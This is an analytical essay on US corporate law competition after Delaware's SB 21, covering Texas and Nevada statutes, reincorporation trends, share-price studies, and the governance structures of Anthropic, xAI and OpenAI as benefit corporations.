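Texas governor Greg Abbott signed SB 29, a corporate law package, on 14 May 2025, seven weeks after SB 21 passed. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Texas Corporate Law* describes SB 29 as part of a wave of state laws that followed the Tesla pay ruling and aimed to attract Delaware companies. Partners at Foley & Lardner, a firm that advises companies on where to incorporate, took part in the legislative effort behind SB 29.

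SB 29 lets a listed Texas company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of its shares, up to 3%. The company must adopt the limit in its charter or its bylaws, the internal rules that a board can often change without a shareholder vote. Delaware has no minimum ownership requirement. Tesla adopted the full 3%, a stake worth about $42 billion (Sautter and Baheti 2026, *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights*). To bring a derivative suit over Musk's next pay award, a shareholder or group of shareholders would need to own that much stock.

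In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas enforced the limit, dismissing a derivative suit at Southwest Airlines because the plaintiff's 100 shares fell below the 3% threshold the airline had adopted. According to SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Legal & litigation risk* (2026), this is the first known federal decision to enforce such a rule.

Defenders of the limit say that small shareholders can pool their holdings. Sautter and Baheti doubt that this is realistic. Most individuals hold shares through a broker, so they can find one another only with the company's help. A Texas company can also refuse to open its records to a shareholder who expects to sue it.

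Ribstein defended Nevada law on the grounds that small companies may face lawsuits costing more than they could recover. That argument does not justify a minimum percentage stake for suing very well. In a company worth $100 million, a 3% stake is worth $3 million, which a serious investor might own. In a larger company, fewer people can afford the stake needed to sue, even though the company can more easily pay for its defence and its controller's deals involve more money.

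SB 29 also wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. It is unclear whether Texas courts will still make a controller prove that a deal was fair. The state's new Business Court opened in September 2024 and received 192 cases in its first year, so it has few precedents. According to *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026), SB 29 provides that other states' laws and rulings may not override the plain meaning of the Texas code. Texas therefore gave up the quickest way to offer companies familiar law, which was to tell its judges to follow Delaware's decisions, as Kahan and Kamar had imagined a rival state doing.

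Nevada passed its own statute, AB 239, in the same month. A controller's only duty to other shareholders there is now to refrain from using undue influence to make a director or officer breach their own duties. If disinterested directors approve a controller's deal, the courts presume it fair. Nevada still lacks a separate business court because its constitution does not yet allow one.

In both Nevada and Delaware, approval by the right directors can now protect most controller deals without a vote by minority shareholders. SB 21 therefore moved Delaware's law towards Nevada's and narrowed the difference that Barzuza had described.

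### Which companies have moved

Analysis Group tracks reincorporations by companies worth more than $250 million. In 2022 and 2023, Delaware gained four more of these companies than it lost. *DExit* reports that sixteen left and five arrived from January 2024 to June 2025. The tracker's second update adds twelve departures, most of them to Texas.

Foley & Lardner, which counts proposals as well as completed moves, found that about 49 listed Delaware companies asked shareholders to approve a departure between January 2024 and March 2026, or roughly 22 a year. That is fewer than the roughly 32 moves a year, in all directions, in the count Kahan cites for 1995 to 2013, but most of those earlier moves went to Delaware. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), only two of the companies that had left by January 2026 were large enough for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

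Nevada attracted most of the early departures. Of the eighteen companies that proposed to leave Delaware in the first half of 2025, twelve chose Nevada and one chose Texas, according to ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved to Nevada that summer and urged the companies it invests in to do the same, complaining of subjective rulings in the Court of Chancery and greater risk for directors. Texas has since caught up. It drew nearly half of the companies leaving Delaware in 2026, up from one in six two years earlier, according to Hunter's *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (2026).

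Most of the companies that leave have a founder or someone else who controls them. ISS's list includes four companies that the Dolan family controls, among them AMC Networks and Madison Square Garden Sports. *The State of US Reincorporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, likewise finds that moves in the 2025 season were generally limited to companies with significant or controlling shareholders.

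Dell is a controlled company, since Michael Dell holds 78% of the votes, although Foley & Lardner names it as an early example of a company without a controller that proposed a move. Shareholders approved the move to Texas in June 2026 with 94% in favour, according to Analysis Group, or 97%, according to *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026). If every share was voted, between 73% and 86% of the votes that Michael Dell did not hold were in favour. He could have moved the company without them, but most outside investors seem to have had no objection.

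Votes were closer at companies without a controlling shareholder. At Datadog, 57% of votes backed the move to Nevada. If every share voted and that 57% included the largest voting shareholder's 17%, about 48% of the other votes supported the move.

ExxonMobil's shareholders approved its move to Texas in May 2026 with 71.3% support, but the company left New Jersey, so Delaware did not lose a charter. *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas* (Walter, 2026) notes that ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise institutional investors on how to vote, opposed the move because it would make it harder for shareholders to sue.

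Exxon's vote is good evidence that many investors will accept Texas law at a company they trust. But they could only accept the board's choice or stay in New Jersey, so the vote does not show that they prefer Texas to every alternative. Kahan's "crawl upwards" is also possible here.

New listings offer some evidence about founders who still have shares to sell, the group for whom Winter's argument is strongest. Nevada had about 17% of new listings in 2025 and Texas about 4%, according to Foley & Lardner. In the first half of 2026, Delaware had 57 of 200 newly listed companies and the Cayman Islands 109, according to Ben Edwards's figures, which *IPOs* (2026) summarises. These figures are harder to interpret because 112 of the 200 were shell companies that exist only to merge with another business, and Musk's SpaceX raised $85 billion of the $129 billion that the operating companies raised.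 SpaceX had moved its charter from Delaware to Texas.

Chekroun and colleagues forecast that Delaware will keep companies with dispersed shareholders and lose some that have a controlling shareholder to Texas and Nevada. Most departures so far fit this forecast, though Datadog's does not.

### How share prices reacted to SB 21

Shareholders had no vote on SB 21, so share prices are the best evidence of what they thought it would cost them. In one event study, *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, Khoo and Tallarita found that Delaware companies lost value compared with others. In another, *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff found no difference.

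| | Khoo and Tallarita | Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 largest in Delaware and 1,000 largest US companies chartered elsewhere | S&P 500 |
| Period | Short window around 18 February 2025 | 17 February to 26 March 2025, and selected days within it |
| Controls | Size, profitability, debt and other characteristics | Overall market movement only |
| Delaware companies compared with others | 1.4% lower, or about $700 billion | No detectable difference |
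| Delaware companies with unequal voting shares compared with other Delaware companies | 2.3% lower | No detectable difference |
| Authors | Law professors | Economists at a consultancy |

The longer window makes the second study's main test much weaker. If a typical company's return over five weeks differs from the average by 8 percentage points, and two thirds of the 500 companies have Delaware charters, the uncertainty in the gap between the two groups is about 0.76 points (8 × √(1/333 + 1/167)). A real loss of 1.4% is less than twice that, so the test would fail to detect it about half the time. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff also looked at the main legislative dates one by one, which reduces the noise, and still detected no loss. They describe their analysis as simple and say it lacks controls such a study would normally need.

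Their sample may also be poorly suited to testing the concerns of SB 21's critics. S&P 500 companies attract a lot of scrutiny, and Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff themselves suggest that such companies may be at little risk of the misconduct the critics fear. Khoo and Tallarita's sample includes many smaller companies, where a controller may face fewer constraints.

But S&P 500 companies account for most of the value of the US stock market. If those with Delaware charters lost nothing, the total loss must have been far below $700 billion. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff's study gives some reason to doubt that the largest companies lost value.

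The pattern within Khoo and Tallarita's results is more persuasive than the total. Companies where the largest voting block exceeded 15% lost 1.5% more than other Delaware companies, and a further 0.25% for each additional 10 percentage points of votes. We would expect this if investors feared that SB 21 would let controllers take more for themselves. Losses began well below the new one-third threshold, which also makes sense because the old law could treat someone with 21.9% as a controller and the new law does not.

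Other news could produce a similar pattern, because companies with powerful founders are often technology companies, whose shares tend to move together. As with earlier statutes, these shared movements do not average out in a large sample. Khoo and Tallarita's controls reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

They also found little or no price reaction to the 2024 *Match* decision, and inferred that investors were comfortable with the old rule. This is weaker evidence, because a ruling that investors expected should not move prices, even if they dislike the rule.

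Both pairs of authors may be biased. Charles River Associates, where Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff work, supplies expert witnesses for business lawsuits. Tallarita teaches at Harvard and has written with Bebchuk. On balance, SB 21 probably cost shareholders something in companies with strong controllers, though these studies cannot establish how much. Bebchuk's theory predicts harm in such companies, while a loss there is harder to reconcile with Winter's theory.

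### How share prices reacted to the moves

The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, at a university in Dallas, studied the shares of 47 companies that announced a move to another state, mostly Texas or Nevada. Their average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was −0.22%, well within the range of chance.

The study was unlikely to detect an effect of ordinary size. Results for individual companies varied by about 2.86 percentage points, so the uncertainty in the average is about 0.42 points (2.86 ÷ √47). By the initiative's estimate, the study could reliably detect only an effect of 1.1 points or more, while changes in corporate governance typically move prices by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Detecting an effect of 0.5 points would require about five times as many companies.

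The result's margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.1% to a gain of about 0.6%, which excludes the 1.28% average gain that Romano reported for earlier moves, most of them to Delaware. The comparison is rough, because many older studies added up returns over several days, but there is no sign that investors welcome moves to Texas and Nevada as they once welcomed moves to Delaware.

Problems with dates make the SMU study less reliable. The researchers had not yet checked 30 of the 49 announcement dates in their wider sample, and they had already corrected some by several months. They also date each move from the first SEC filing. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, announced its board's approval in September 2024, but the researchers replaced that date with the date of a filing in October. Investors who had read the announcement would have reacted before the day the study measures.

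### The right to put proposals to shareholders

For more than 80 years, a federal rule, Rule 14a-8, has let shareholders put proposals on the agenda of a listed company's annual meeting. Most proposals are not binding, but they let a small investor put a subject such as executive pay to a shareholder vote. On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule and leave shareholder proposals to the states and each company's own documents.

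Texas passed a law on the subject, SB 1057, in 2025. Delaware had never addressed it, but on 9 November 2026 its bar council published a draft that would take effect only if the SEC goes ahead.

| | Federal rule | Texas law, for companies that opt in | Delaware draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest qualifying holding | $2,000 | $1 million or 3% of voting shares, whichever is less | $250,000, or $1 million shared by up to ten holders |
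| How long held | Three years | Six months | One year |
| Other conditions | | Proposer must solicit holders of 67% of the votes | Only companies worth at least $30 billion, with five years' grace after listing and at most three proposals |

For any company worth more than about $33 million, the Texas minimum is $1 million in shares, far less than the 3% that Tesla requires for a lawsuit. The duty to solicit holders of two thirds of the votes may be the greater obstacle, because it requires a campaign across most of the company's shareholders. Sautter and Baheti point out that a board can impose these conditions by changing the bylaws, so a shareholder who qualifies now may no longer qualify later, even without selling any shares.

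Managers would gain if the SEC went ahead, because they would face fewer shareholder proposals. Under Delaware's draft, only shareholders of the largest companies would have a right to make proposals, and it would be narrower than the one they have now. The draft fits Roe's theory that the federal threat restrains Delaware, since the state's lawyers are proposing less for shareholders than federal law required just as the federal government withdraws. But the lawyers would restrict shareholders much less than Texas does, although they could have copied its terms or offered shareholders nothing.

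The council is taking comments on the draft until 8 January 2027 and wants the legislature to have the rules in place before the 2028 annual meeting season.

### How far companies can rely on Texas

Romano attributed companies' trust in Delaware to the state's dependence on charter revenue. Texas does not depend on that revenue, so a new government could change policy at little cost to the state. On 3 November 2026, Democrats won the governor's office and one chamber of the legislature, and took all three seats on the court that hears appeals from the Business Court. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had voted against creating the Business Court as a state legislator. Its judges serve only two-year terms, and those Abbott reappointed in July still need the state senate's approval.

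Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, expects the result to weaken the technology leaders who want corporate law that favours insiders. Hunter thinks SB 1057 is unlikely to be repealed for now, because Republicans still control the state senate, but finds the courts harder to predict. Appeal courts have yet to consider much of Texas's new law, so new judges could change what it means without a new statute.

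The trading firm Virtu Financial nevertheless approved its own move to Texas after the election. A Delaware charter would have offered more assurance about future rules, so Virtu either expects the Texas rules to last or values their current benefits enough to risk a change.

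## Public benefit corporation law and the charters of Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic kept its Delaware charter when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, although Texas and Nevada were both trying to attract founder-controlled companies. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware's statute gives PBC directors little guidance on how to weigh the public good against profit, and only shareholders can enforce the duty to do so. How a PBC balances the two therefore depends heavily on who chooses its directors, and Anthropic's charter sets out an unusual method for choosing them.

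### The duty to balance

A Delaware company becomes a public benefit corporation by declaring itself one in its charter and naming at least one specific public benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Directors must balance three interests, which the statute does not rank: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

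Suppose an AI developer's board can release a model now or spend three months fixing a safety problem, at a cost of $500 million in sales. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could choose the delay if they thought it would eventually benefit shareholders, for instance by avoiding lawsuits. The directors of a public benefit corporation could choose it to protect the public, even if they expected shareholders to end up poorer. But they could also weigh the danger, decide that the revenue matters more, and release the model.

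Section 365 of the statute protects the directors in both cases. They satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the business judgment rule that protects directors of ordinary companies. Under the section, directors also owe no duty to anyone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct.

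Owning shares does not in itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director with $100 million of stock who votes to release the model will therefore usually count as disinterested. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the three interests, the failure is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter clause that excuses directors from damages for carelessness will then normally cover this failure too.

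In July 2026 the Court of Chancery issued its first written decision applying these rules to a change in control of a PBC (Greco and Guarnera 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). MPower Financing, a student lender, was short of cash in early 2025 and close to breaching the terms of its debt. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted financing from two existing lenders that would let them raise their stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule from a 1986 case involving Revlon. The court held that this rule conflicts with the duty to balance and does not bind directors of a PBC. It dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members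 were disinterested.

The ruling gives PBC directors a defence against shareholders who want the highest price, but it does not require them to use that freedom to benefit the public. The plaintiffs complained only about their own financial interests and did not challenge how the committee had weighed anyone else's. The court left open whether it might, in another case, review how reasonably directors had balanced those interests.

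### Who can enforce the duty

Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, individually or together, can sue over the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. This makes these suits harder to bring than ordinary derivative suits, for which, as Open Casebook notes, Delaware sets no minimum holding. Someone injured by an AI product can still sue under tort law, but cannot ask a court to enforce the public benefit.

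Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake needed to bring such a suit. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Now that the shares trade on Nasdaq, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A charity or a few wealthy individuals could afford that. Texas's 3% limit would come to more than $40 billion at a company of this size.

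But plaintiffs would find it hard to win, because they would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational. Under the same duty, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could also sue because the board had given too little weight to profit.

Shareholders learn about the public benefit mainly from a statement that the company must give them at least every two years. It covers the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. But anyone can become a shareholder of a listed company by buying one share, so a listed company's statement is unlikely to stay private.

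### The 2020 amendments

Delaware created the PBC in 2013 and at first made it hard for an existing company to adopt or abandon the form. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the special votes required for such changes, and a guide from the law schools' association AALS (2021) gives the threshold as two thirds. Under the Delaware General Assembly's original act, some shareholders who opposed a company's becoming a PBC could also demand appraisal, which required the company to buy their shares at a value set by a court.

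The legislature removed these rules in 2020. The section that contained them now deals only with mergers between PBCs and nonprofits, so the ordinary procedure applies. The board proposes a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it.

Suppose a private PBC worth $10 billion wants to become an ordinary company and holders of 40% of the shares object. They could have blocked the change under the old rule, but they can't under the present one. The old rules could also make it expensive to become a PBC. If an ordinary company of the same value did so despite objections from holders of 10% of its shares, it might have had to pay them about $1 billion in cash.

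The amendments also extended the threshold for shareholder lawsuits to every kind of action. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) allowed shareholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, so a smaller shareholder could have argued that the rule didn't prevent them from bringing another kind.

These changes look like what Bebchuk's theory predicts for rules that affect outsiders. Managers and majority shareholders gained freedom to change their minds, while the people a public benefit is meant to help had no say. But charter revenue is unlikely to have been an important motive. Delaware taxes a PBC like any other corporation, so it earns nothing extra when one of its companies converts. It gains revenue only if a company that wanted to be a PBC would otherwise have gone to another state.

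Other states also let companies incorporate as benefit corporations. Texas's 2017 statute follows Delaware's closely. Nevada's requires a general benefit to society and the environment, judged against an outside standard, which is more demanding on paper and not an obvious way to attract companies from Delaware. A more favourable explanation for Delaware's 2020 amendments is that companies may be more willing to make a public commitment if they can later withdraw it. On balance, the amendments look more like the routine updating that Romano describes than a response to a rival state.

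But they weakened the commitment. Unless its charter requires more, a company can now drop its public benefit if its board and the holders of a majority of its votes agree.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its share sale, describes five classes of common stock that separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

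| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
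| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, no matter how many more Class A shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven therefore own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but this would not affect the Class F share's votes.

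Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes oppose a proposal, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the proposal fails. The share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days.

When the trust was set up, it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising in stages to three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that it has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

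Four of the five trustee positions were filled when Anthropic went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

### Who decides what

The trust and the founders have power over different questions, so comparing their percentages of the vote is misleading.

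| Question | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust, though one seat needs an additional approval |
| The other three directors | The founders |
| General shareholder votes | The founders |
| Who is chief executive | The board, and so the trust's four directors if they agree |
| Strategy and daily business | Management, supervised by the board |

Some decisions need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders. In a merger, for example, a board that the trust's directors dominate would have to propose the deal, and the founders would then have enough votes to approve or reject it.

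The trust's greatest power is its indirect power over the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a founder. Four directors' votes would be enough to dismiss him, and the trust could replace any of its own directors who refused to vote that way. The founders could keep him on the board, but their three directors could not outvote the other four.

This majority can be fragile. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four board seats filled by the trust was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not have dismissed him if the other three all objected, unless a conflict of interest had removed his casting vote.

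The legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to make a dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees might face similar resistance if the staff sided with the founders.

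The trust has much less influence on an urgent decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trust receives advance notice of some important steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors a chance to object. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such release decisions to go to the board. The board oversees management and could still intervene, but it would have to learn of the problem in time.

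Outside investors lost influence when Anthropic listed. Holders of its voting preferred shares had elected one director, but the general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat. Investors will not gain much even when the Class F share disappears. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will then be staggered, with about a third of its seats up for election each year, and the trust will still choose most of its members.

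The trust may nevertheless protect ordinary shareholders from the founders. The founders and the trust both appear to count as controllers under SB 21, because the founders have most of the general votes and the trust elects most of the board. If Anthropic made a deal with its founders, approval by a committee of independent directors could protect the deal from challenge. The trust would have elected many of those directors, so the founders would have less influence over them than a controller who picks the whole board.

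This protection is weaker on the committee that nominates Anthropic's directors. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controller from some of its independence rules, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a founder of the company and the chief executive's sister.

### How the trust can lose its powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes two ways to change the trust arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could change it together, or a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees. The trust's designers called the second option a failsafe against the trustees. The required majority would rise over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the need for commitment grew.

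Critics soon asked whether this left the trust with any real power. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders did not know how large a majority was needed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that one route to amendment required 85% of the votes. According to loops, by October 2026 nothing in the charter let shareholders override the trust without its consent, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, also noted that the trust's terms were undisclosed while Anthropic was already meeting potential investors.

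The prospectus appeared four days later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees' Class E shares carry votes on certain protections in the charter. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several groups would have to agree.

The founders' new votes also alter the original failsafe if it still requires a large majority of general votes and Class F votes count towards it. Outside investors have at most 49.9% of those votes, so they could not reach such a majority without the founders. The failsafe originally protected investors from the trustees, but it would then mainly protect the founders, whom the trustees are supposed to help oversee.

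Employees would be the main check on founders who wanted to weaken the trust. They might refuse to go along, especially if they joined Anthropic because of its mission. But OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive against the board, and employees who own stock have a financial reason to oppose trustees who want to slow the business down. The trust is therefore most useful when the founders disagree with their staff or with each other. It could also act before its opponents organised a vote.

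### The case for and against the design

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a way to adapt normal corporate governance to the unusual challenges of very powerful AI. Directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit allows them to put safety ahead of profit, but if shareholders elect the whole board, they can replace directors who do so. Trustees who own no shares have no financial reason to replace those directors.

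The founders' votes address the same pressure from investors. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei has one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. Without the Class F share, outside investors would have elected the three remaining directors and decided every general vote. The prospectus describes the founders as well placed to be stewards of the mission, but the trust will matter more when they have left.

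This reasoning assumes that the founders and trustees will use their freedom well. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore understand the mission or be reluctant to challenge the founders. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The current trustees' experience in health, security and economics supports that view, although people outside the AI industry may also be more independent of it.

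In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the trust could harm both investors and the mission. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for bodies like it, which can override investors and choose their own successors. The only earlier example they found outside AI was at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, then owned by Unilever. They conclude that its guardians cost investors money and achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They think this danger may explain why Anthropic gave investors a "kill switch" over the trust.

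One failure at an ice cream company is weak evidence about an AI developer, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses. Fortune (2026) adds OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second bad outcome, but that is still very few cases. The paper's more general point does not depend on them. Nothing in the legal position of unaccountable trustees makes them good at serving the public, and the public cannot remove them if they do it badly. A kill switch solves that problem only if the people who hold it want what the public wants.

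Investors do not seem to have been put off. Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but sold them for $83, and they closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. It raised about $119.5 billion before costs, including money that went to existing shareholders and $26 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies.

Winter's argument should apply well here, because buyers could read about the founders' and trust's powers before they paid. But the price does not show how much those powers cost, because nobody knows what buyers would have paid for an Anthropic with ordinary voting rights. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, so by Bebchuk's reasoning they would want control if it was worth more to them than a tenth of what it cost all shareholders together, whether they valued it for their own sake or the mission's.

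According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter's figures also show that since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on keeping control.

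### xAI and the Nevada benefit corporation

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how easily a company can abandon a public benefit when nobody outside management has the power to defend it. xAI was formed in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

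Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Investors in the AI business now own shares in SpaceX, a Texas corporation, so Texas law governs what its directors and Musk owe them. SpaceX is an ordinary for-profit company, so its directors have no statutory duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

A founder with enough votes could have dropped public benefit status in either Nevada or Delaware, so xAI's decision to drop it does not show that Nevada's statute is weaker. The difference between xAI and Anthropic lies mainly in their charters. Anthropic's founders cannot remove the public benefit with their votes alone, because the board has to propose the change and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

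The law professors Fan and Nguyen, who studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose relying less on such voluntary arrangements and amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. Anthropic already has a committee for safety and risk, but a legal requirement would also apply to companies that do not want one. Charter competition is an obstacle because, if Delaware alone adopted the rule, a developer that disliked it could incorporate in Texas or Nevada. Delaware would then lose a charter without any public benefit from the rule at that company. A federal requirement, or a state rule for every developer that does business in the state, would be harder to avoid.

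### Does legal form change what AI companies do?

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), which compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine whether a company's legal structure affects its conduct. All three claim to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but their structures differ. Google's parent Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust. OpenAI has changed from a nonprofit to a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and then to a PBC under a nonprofit's control.

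Lévesque examines each company's structure and practices and considers how anyone could enforce its mission. The study can compare the companies with one another and OpenAI at different times. Lévesque concludes that all three eventually put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, largely because AI is so expensive to develop that companies must keep raising capital whatever their structure.

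Anthropic's finances support that explanation. According to Zinner, the company has about $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, enough for the first year's payments but only about an eighth of the total.

Many of these commitments are to suppliers that also own non-voting shares. Their contracts can set conditions for financing and penalties for unpaid rent. Anthropic's charter protects the company from shareholders' votes but does not remove its obligations under these contracts. Zinner adds that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

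According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow its development of AI unless the rest of the industry does the same. On whether to slow down, then, a PBC with a trust has so far chosen much the same course as an ordinary company might. This need not mean that Anthropic has put profit first, since a company might reasonably think that slowing down alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals.

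Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal structure. They also differ in their leaders, products and sources of funding, and founders who care more about safety may choose a different structure. OpenAI's changes of form do not isolate the effect either, because its costs and commercial opportunities grew greatly over the same years.

Lévesque's comparison is also better suited to routine conduct than to emergencies. The trust's power to replace directors might make no visible difference for years and then determine whether Anthropic withdraws a dangerous model. The study is good evidence that stating a public benefit in a charter does not remove commercial pressure, but it cannot show how the trust would act in a crisis, because Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to overrule its founders in public.

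## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions two attorneys general set

OpenAI began as a charity, so it had to negotiate its structure with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the two states' chief law officers, whereas Anthropic's founders helped design its trust. In October 2025, OpenAI and the attorneys general settled on terms that specify who appoints OpenAI's directors and when those directors must ignore profit.

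### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, according to papers from OpenAI (2017). OpenAI, Inc. was a nonprofit without shares, so nobody owned it. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and nonprofit groups, quotes the nonprofit's purpose: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not to serve "the private gain of any person". By AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

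Donations soon fell short of what the work cost. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers note that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up a for-profit company under its own control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, put the cap at 100 times the money invested. OpenAI warned investors that the mission took precedence over profit and that the company might never make a profit.

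In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would fund projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI's lawyers later said that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and that others had invested only on condition that the structure changed soon. Winter expected this kind of pressure from capital markets to protect shareholders from managers, but here it worked against a charity's control of a company.

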